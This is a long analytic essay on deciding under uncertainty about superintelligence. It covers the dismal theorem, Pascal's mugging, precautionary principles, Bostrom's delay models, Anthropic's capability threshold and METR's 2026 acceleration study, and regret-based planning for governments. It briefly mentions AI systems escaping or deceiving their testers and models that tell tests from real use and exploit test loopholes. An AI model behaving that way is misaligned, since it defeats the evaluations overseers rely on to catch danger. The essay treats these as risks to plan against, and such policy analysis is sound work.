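The uncertainty must also come from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance, so that evidence can reduce it. A test can justify a delay without being perfect. If it catches a share s of dangerous technologies and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 2.6 + 5s, which exceeds 4.5 when s is more than 38%.

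### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the most ambitious argument from uncertainty to precaution. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) starts from 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The usual best estimate was 3°C. Weitzman crudely averaged the studies and got a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

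He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gas from soils and permafrost. Without any feedback, a doubling would warm the planet by 1.2°C. With feedback of strength g, the warming is

S = 1.2/(1 − g).

Warming of 3°C corresponds to a g of 0.6. Weitzman used an estimate that the extra gas would add 0.067 to g. That would raise 3°C to 3.6°C, but it would raise 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C, because g is already close to 1 at those higher levels of warming. He concluded that a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C were reasonable guesses for two centuries ahead. Climate scientists have since become more confident that sensitivity is lower than those extremes, but the theorem does not depend on these figures.

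Weitzman's argument that uncertainty about climate damages supports precaution depends on fat tails. A distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially, and Weitzman argues that limited data tends to produce one. If forecasters know both the average and the spread of a bell curve, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is 1 in 3.5 million. If they know the average but have to estimate the spread from nine past observations, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,700 under the standard calculation.

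Fat tails matter for policy because losses may grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Suppose each in a series of possible disasters is half as likely as the one before but twice as damaging. If the first has a probability of ½ and causes a loss of 2, every disaster adds 1 to the expected loss, and an endless series makes it infinite. Weitzman's dismal theorem applies this idea to consumption. If uncertainty about the climate has a fat tail and people are at all averse to risk, the expected value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure that unit.

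Weitzman did not recommend that. He avoided the infinity by capping how bad a catastrophe can be. The cap is similar to the value that economists put on a human life when they assess safety rules, but it applies to civilisation as a whole. The answer depends heavily on where the cap is set. In the series above, stopping after 20 disasters gives an expected loss of 20, and stopping after 40 gives 40.

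In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. These conditions can easily fail. If each disaster in the series cost only 1.5 times as much as the one before, starting from 1.5, the total would never exceed 3, however long the series went on. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical form he had given them.

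Nordhaus's reply convincingly limits the theorem, and it applies to superintelligence too. If we count only people now alive, the loss can't exceed about 8 billion lives, so the expected loss is finite and the size of the probability matters again. If we also count possible future people, the limit is far higher and much harder to estimate. But the possible benefits of superintelligence might also have a fat tail, and an infinite expected gain minus an infinite expected loss has no defined value. These objections don't undermine Weitzman's more modest lesson that an analyst shouldn't exclude the worst cases just because they are unlikely.

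### Pascal's mugging

An argument from unlikely but enormous harms can justify anything if taken far enough. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger without a weapon asks for $10 and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a thousand trillion lives. The victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true, so paying the $10 would save 1,000 lives in expectation. If the victim thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

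Most philosophers who defend precaution exclude such cases. According to Hopster, imagined disasters must reach a minimal level of plausibility before they justify measures, a condition that the philosopher Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". One way to apply it is to ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on how people divide it up. Ten thousand separate causes of disaster, each with a chance of just under one in a million, add up to a risk of almost 1%, so a government that applied the cutoff to each cause separately would ignore a serious danger.

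Asking what supports the probability is more useful. Nothing suggests that the stranger is more likely to save lives if the victim pays than if the victim refuses, so the promise gives no reason to pay. Ord and colleagues made the same reply about dropping a pencil. A threat is different if it has a mechanism people can examine and there is some evidence for the mechanism's parts.

By this standard, concern about superintelligence is not a Pascal's mugging. The median AI researcher gave about a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is far above the range where the problem arises. In explaining why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculated in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the risk by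 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

This doesn't make every proposal worthwhile. Nobody knows whether the institute could reduce the risk by 0.1%. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it will, the expected benefit falls to about eight lives. An advocate could raise that figure by counting trillions of possible future people, but the argument would then be closer to Pascal's mugging, even though the risk of extinction itself is not tiny.

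### When every option is risky

Governments often express caution through a precautionary principle, and its wording makes a large difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautionary measures even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Supporters point to asbestos, which regulators did not restrict for years because nobody had conclusively shown it was harmful.

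Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify an expensive precaution. People buy smoke alarms for the same reason. He objects to the strong version of the principle, which he calls "literally paralyzing" because regulating, doing nothing and every step in between create some risk. Testing a new drug for longer, for example, protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for it.

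Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than missing out on a gain of the same size, they tend to believe nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is, or overlook the side effects of regulation.

Politicians on both sides of the AI debate already appeal to precaution. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a warning that AI agents might escape human control if nobody acts. It also quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who rejected a pause because China would not stop: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

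Putting numbers on both dangers can break the deadlock. In the earlier example, waiting and learning the truth was worth 7.6, compared with 4.5 for going ahead. Suppose a pause also creates a chance q that a careless rival launches first, with a 10% risk of disaster instead of 5%, and that everyone shares the results. The rival's launch is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100, or −2.8. Waiting is now worth

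7.6(1 − q) − 2.8q = 7.6 − 10.4q,

which is better than going ahead only if q is below about 30%. An enforceable international agreement would lower q, so the same evidence could support a joint pause and count against a unilateral one.

Sunstein's objection does not defeat every strong precautionary rule. Sachs (2011) argues that strong precaution can give practical guidance, using American toxic chemicals law as an example. A rule requiring a company to show that a particular product is safe tells officials what to do. It may still be a bad rule if the delay causes more harm than it prevents, which has to be judged from the consequences.

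### Planning for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to avoid paralysis by restricting when precaution applies. His version uses maximin, one of several decision rules that don't need a probability for each outcome. Maximin selects the option whose worst result is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why nobody should use maximin for every decision. Suppose one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin selects the first option, because 6 is better than 5. But if the first scenario has a 99% chance, the first option yields 6.99 on average and the second yields 14.9.

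Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner allows maximin only if four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is a family that insures its house, paying an affordable premium to avoid a loss it could not bear.

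The dispute over superintelligence largely meets the requirement about probabilities, because careful people's estimates range from well below 1% to above 50%. Most people would also call human extinction unacceptable. People disagree more about whether it is a realistic outcome, but the arguments and expert opinion are strong enough that officials shouldn't dismiss it as a fantasy.

The requirement of a guaranteed minimum is harder to meet. A government that bans superintelligence at home cannot guarantee that no other country will build one, and a world without superintelligence could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the worst case of every option is human extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another. A lasting, well-enforced global ban would come closer to providing the guarantee that Gardiner's rule requires.

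Even where the conditions hold, unknown probabilities may not be the best reason to focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. On that view, a cautious government might refuse to accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, whether the 10% was precise or only the middle of a wide range.

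### What a delay costs

People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases would disagree that the gains above Gardiner's minimum matter little. Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case that delay does great harm. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

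His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would rise to about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

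which is true for any x below 97%.

This limit depends on the enormous assumed benefit. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The model also leaves out future generations, and Bostrom notes that he had earlier found that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced extinction risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and had almost no relevance to policy. The reply was that the interests of people alive today are one part of a more complicated moral view, and worth examining separately.

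Few people propose waiting forever, so the harm from a limited delay is more relevant. In Bostrom's models, everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Someone who waits a year has a 97.5% chance of surviving to see the launch, so waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk to about 18% or less.

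That figure overstates the harm of a short delay. The 170,000 daily deaths add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model. At the actual rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if progress in safety reduced the risk even slightly, from 20% to about 19.4%.

Under his own assumptions, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years. The best delay is short if safety research goes very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because waiting then achieves little. It is longest when progress is fairly slow but still useful. Someone who is old, ill or poor also has more reason to want an early launch than someone young and comfortable.

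*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more. People who care only about their own survival may therefore accept risks that would be bad for humanity. The paper adds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction.

Bostrom's most useful model includes safety tests. Once the AI system exists, its risk of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. These average 50%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. If developers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower the average to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. If they already knew the risk was 50%, they would learn nothing from the same test. Testing is valuable here because the range of possible risks is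 wide. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will delay a launch when a system fails.

### Whether learning will come in time

In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim that the number is precise. It reflects basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and he concludes that development should pause now.

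This would be a weak argument for a temporary pause if no amount of waiting could resolve the disagreements. In the earlier example, waiting without learning and then going ahead was worth only 2.6. Irving's case is stronger if he means that researchers cannot find the answers *at the present speed*. A pause would then give them time to learn before the decision, or to make the systems safer without settling every dispute.

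Irving gives reasons to expect this in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026 and published by Reed (2026). All the evidence about AI companies' safety plans comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways. He expects AI behaviour to change when systems surpass their human supervisors, which is when existing experiments stop being informative. He describes a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Developers could correct that mistake and try again, but a serious failure with a superintelligence might be irreversible.

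Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to study the transition through mathematics and scaled-down experiments. Even a negative result could help by showing that one approach to safety doesn't work. We don't know whether this research would catch anything close to the 38% of dangerous systems that the earlier example requires, although the required share would fall if we lost less by waiting.

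Irving thinks a pause in training new models would mean giving up fairly little. People have only begun to learn how to use existing models, so the economy could keep benefiting from them for years. He accepts that a pause involves a trade-off, since stronger models would do more. His argument addresses lost economic growth better than Bostrom's main concern, the people who would die before superintelligence could find cures.

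The two also differ on when researchers will learn the most. Bostrom generally favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could then study the real system. If they can contain and test it without triggering the catastrophe they are trying to prevent, much of the learning will come after AGI exists but before the irreversible step. But a system that can escape or deceive its testers during the pause would bring that step forward, so a pause that begins only once the system exists may be too late.

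## A safety threshold that falls inside the margin of error: Anthropic and METR in 2026

If a pause can begin too late, people need to agree beforehand on what should trigger it. Some AI companies have tried to do this with if-then commitments, in which they promise to add safeguards or take other action if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. People who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 can accept the same commitment, because it requires little until a model comes close to the threshold. The company has to measure a model's abilities instead of forecasting a date, but its measurements may be too imprecise to show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

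### Safety buffers and the decision of May 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It planned to test its models at least every time their effective compute grew fourfold, and wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. This safety buffer meant that a model that only just avoided triggering the warning could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the threshold.

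A fixed buffer runs out sooner when progress speeds up. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year (9 × 9), and the buffer lasts less than five months.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay on the basic safeguards (AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2) only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. If the company couldn't tell, it had to act as though the model had crossed a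 threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. The threshold was the ability to help people with only basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could not rule it out in Opus 4, so it added filters to block dangerous requests and tightened security against theft of the model.

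The decision was fairly easy because unnecessary filters would have done little harm. They covered a narrow range of subjects, so most users would hardly have noticed them, whereas a missing safeguard could have contributed to a mass killing. But the filters could help only if they worked, and according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that it had not noticed at the time. The Next Web reported the scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

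### What Anthropic means by twice as fast

The threshold at issue in 2026 concerns AI that automates AI research. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall abilities, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, so that further acceleration seems likely. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest rate Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

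Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which requires AI to make researchers far more than twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give the ninefold growth. Two years of that growth is 81-fold. If training compute still grows only threefold in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

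Cotra extends this reasoning to labour, assuming that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress then takes about 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra estimates about ten, because researchers find the easy improvements first and need more and more help to keep up the new pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. These answers are rough evidence, but they are consistent with the company as a whole progressing only twice as fast.

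Anthropic has revised the wording of this threshold twice since February 2026. The July revision addresses a case in which AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and a steady rate might continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

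On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to 15 July. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is surely right, since few people would guess from the public wording that the company was so close to its threshold.

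### Eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and records of AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

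Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because speeding up competitors could increase the danger the study was meant to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot judge how much each motive mattered.

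METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through.

The published part of the study relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives METR's results as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them.

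| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with its 95% confidence interval | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each AI model's score. It leaves out METR's choice of which models to include and its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This uncertainty about the statistical model is as large as the uncertainty the interval covers.

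The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with the release of the model Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People outside the company might not have seen these data for a long time, if ever. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one internal model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not intend to release it.

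METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities and made the later rise look too steep, in which case the acceleration would be smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would give no reason to lower the estimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The AI Futures Project used that figure when it revised its forecast in November.

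### How likely it is that the pace has doubled

Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies inside every range in the table, so the study can give only a rough probability that the company has crossed it.

Suppose the true acceleration has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that its median is 1.9. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 2 × 1.96 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

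(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5)/(2 × 1.96) = 0.159.

A value of 2 is then (ln 2 − ln 1.9)/0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above the median, so there is a 37% chance that the true value is above 2.

The answer depends on the assumption. METR's interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, and its midpoint on that scale is about 2.05. If that is the median, the chance rises to 56%. The calculation also ignores what people believed before the study. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone who had good reasons for that forecast should end up below 37%.

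METR and Anthropic also use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's average, the acceleration by Anthropic's standard is 1.9/1.1, or about 1.73, and the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 18%.

### The cost of a false alarm

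Whether a probability of 37% is high enough to act on depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the company has crossed the threshold. F is the cost of a false alarm, when it takes a precaution it didn't need. M is the cost of a miss, when it fails to take one it did need. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

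p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. The next table shows, for different values of p, how much worse than a false alarm a miss has to be before acting is the better choice.

| Assumed acceleration | Chance it exceeds 2 | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 (midpoint of the interval) | 56% | 0.8 false alarms |
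| 1.9 (main estimate) | 37% | 1.7 false alarms |
| 1.73 (faster baseline) | 18% | 4.6 false alarms |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1% | about 80 false alarms |

All four rows use the same relative spread. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the chance in each of the first three rows is high enough to justify acting, so the decision is the same whether the best estimate is slightly above or slightly below two. The chance in the last row is too low, but someone who gives that row a weight of 75% and the main estimate 25% should still put the chance at about 10%, above the 9% trigger.

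An acceleration of 2.05 is hardly more dangerous than one of 1.95, but the rule treats 2 as the line between safety and danger. Anthropic chose a round number to stand for a risk that probably rises gradually, which is another reason not to wait for a more exact measurement before acting.

A guard band is a standard way for engineers to allow for measurement error. Suppose a shaft must be no more than 20 mm wide, and the inspector's gauge is accurate to within 0.02 mm 95% of the time. A shaft that measures exactly 20 mm has about an even chance of being too wide. The inspector therefore accepts only shafts that measure 19.98 mm or less, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 mm below the limit. A shaft that measures exactly 19.98 mm has only about a 2.5% chance of being too wide.

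With the spread assumed above, an equally strict guard band would require Anthropic to act once its estimate of the acceleration reached about 1.46. The 9% rule, which is a little more lenient, would require action at about 1.62. If Anthropic's August estimate was about as uncertain as METR's, either rule would have required action that month, when the company told the public it was below the threshold.

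The analogy is limited because an inspector can check a gauge against objects of known size, but nobody has an AI system with a known rate of progress to check a benchmark against. Measurement is also getting worse. Anthropic's clearest tests have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to register further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A guard band based on last year's errors could therefore be too narrow this year.

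### A low risk and a possible early warning

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also finds it plausible that the company had already crossed METR's "early warning threshold". These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

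METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think the report's evidence established this. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests.

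Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the November study, reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the whole industry in September to slow down.

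Anthropic's caution about declaring the threshold crossed is defensible if "double" must mean at least 2.0 on the best estimate. It is harder to reconcile with the company's reasoning in May 2025, when being unable to rule out a crossing was enough. The July policy covers what the company expects as well as what it observes, so a company that expects to meet the threshold imminently is close to meeting it by that definition.

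### Triggers that fire too easily

A low trigger also produces many false alarms. If a company acts on warnings that each have a 9% chance of being correct, about ten out of every eleven will be false. That is acceptable under the formula only if people respond to every alarm as they did to the first. In practice, staff may start ignoring alarms after so many false ones.

Anthropic came to regard some triggers in its early policy as too sensitive. The policy originally required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not call for those safeguards, and it required more tests at that level instead. Anthropic also found that testing as often as every three months left its teams less time to improve the tests.

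Competition can make a false alarm much more harmful. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor reports that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier pledge to stop training a model above a threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, although people often thought they were binding.

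A company may also move a threshold when its models get close. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. Since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. The new threshold may well describe the danger better, as the company says. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or because the change was convenient. A low threshold that the company raises as soon as its models reach it protects people less than a higher one that it keeps.

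These objections apply mainly to expensive responses. Under the July policy, Anthropic's firmest new duty when a model crosses the threshold is to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. An outside review costs little compared with a halt, since METR's whole study took about half a person-year.

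The same probability can therefore justify some responses and not others. At 37%, a review is worth holding even if missing a needed one would do only twice as much harm as holding an unnecessary one. A halt requires a probability above 50% if an unnecessary halt would do as much harm as a necessary one would prevent. Anthropic's policy allows for this difference by suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the same safeguards.

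## Planning for several possible timelines: the 2026 proposals for governments

Anthropic can rewrite its policy within months, but a government's national rules usually take longer to pass and to undo. Meanwhile, AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

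Their figures went out of date quickly. Using research published before December 2025, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By spring 2026, METR estimated that AI could complete tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% success.

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added that if the risk of losing control of AI is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of advance work on technical problems and on the ability to test AI systems. In a passage quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities advanced suddenly. A government can't recover lost preparation time, whereas it can usually repeal a bad rule, though perhaps not easily.

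*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. For example, if a government won't make AI companies disclose their private records until someone proves there is a danger, the proof may stay hidden in those records.

Rules that make companies report incidents and allow outside testing therefore partly resolve the dilemma. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), better measurement reduces the risks of both overreacting and doing nothing. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

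### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it at RAND in 2003. It suits deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that analysts test each strategy in hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails.

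A small example shows the steps. Suppose a government plans to restrict the training of new AI models once they reach a capability threshold. The analyst first lists what is uncertain:

- the warning time between the threshold and real danger, which could be 3, 6, 12 or 24 months;
- the time the government needs to bring the restriction into force, which could be 2, 8 or 18 months.

The analyst then chooses a measure of success, here whether the restriction takes effect before the danger arrives, and tests the plan against all 12 combinations. The plan fails in the five combinations where the government needs more time than it has.

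Next, the analyst looks for what the five failures have in common and finds that the government needs at least eight months in each. The obvious revision is to pass the law and hire the inspectors beforehand, leaving only two months of work when AI reaches the threshold. The revised plan succeeds in all 12 futures. The analyst then looks for harsher futures, such as one with only a month's warning, and the government decides whether to revise the plan again or accept that weakness.

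The analyst did not have to estimate how likely each future was, so people with very different forecasts can use the same results. But the original plan's failure in five of the 12 futures does not mean it has a 42% chance of failing. If the analyst had considered only warnings of 12 and 24 months, the plan would have failed in one future out of six and looked much safer. The choice of futures can bias the result, much as a choice of probabilities can.

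### Choosing by regret

Often no plan works best in every future. Planners can then compare options by regret, which is an option's loss in a given future minus the loss from the best option in that future. The table shows invented losses for three possible arrival dates for superintelligence, with regrets in brackets.

| Option | Soon | In the 2030s | After 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
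| No preparation | 100 (80) | 30 (20) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Preparation with triggers | 40 (20) | 10 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Immediate halt | 20 (0) | 25 (15) | 40 (40) | 40 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should prepare and set triggers for restrictions. Under maximin, the rule Gardiner defends for some decisions, triggers and a halt tie because each has a worst loss of 40.

The choice depends on whether the triggers work in time. If they come too late when superintelligence arrives soon, the loss might rise from 40 to 90. The largest regret would then be 70 for triggers and 40 for the halt, making the halt the better choice. The two options tie if that loss is 60. If late triggers mean a loss of 90 and timely ones 40, the average loss stays below 60 only if the triggers have more than a 60% chance of coming in time.

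The losses from a halt matter just as much, and people disagree about them. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a halt probably wouldn't last extremely long. If she is right, a loss of 40 is too high for a halt when superintelligence would otherwise arrive after 2050. If the loss were below 20, the halt would have the smallest regret even if the triggers worked perfectly.

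Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. If a halt let a careless rival take the lead, the loss from halting in the early case might be 70 instead of 20. Triggers would then be the best option in the early case, and their largest regret would fall to 5.

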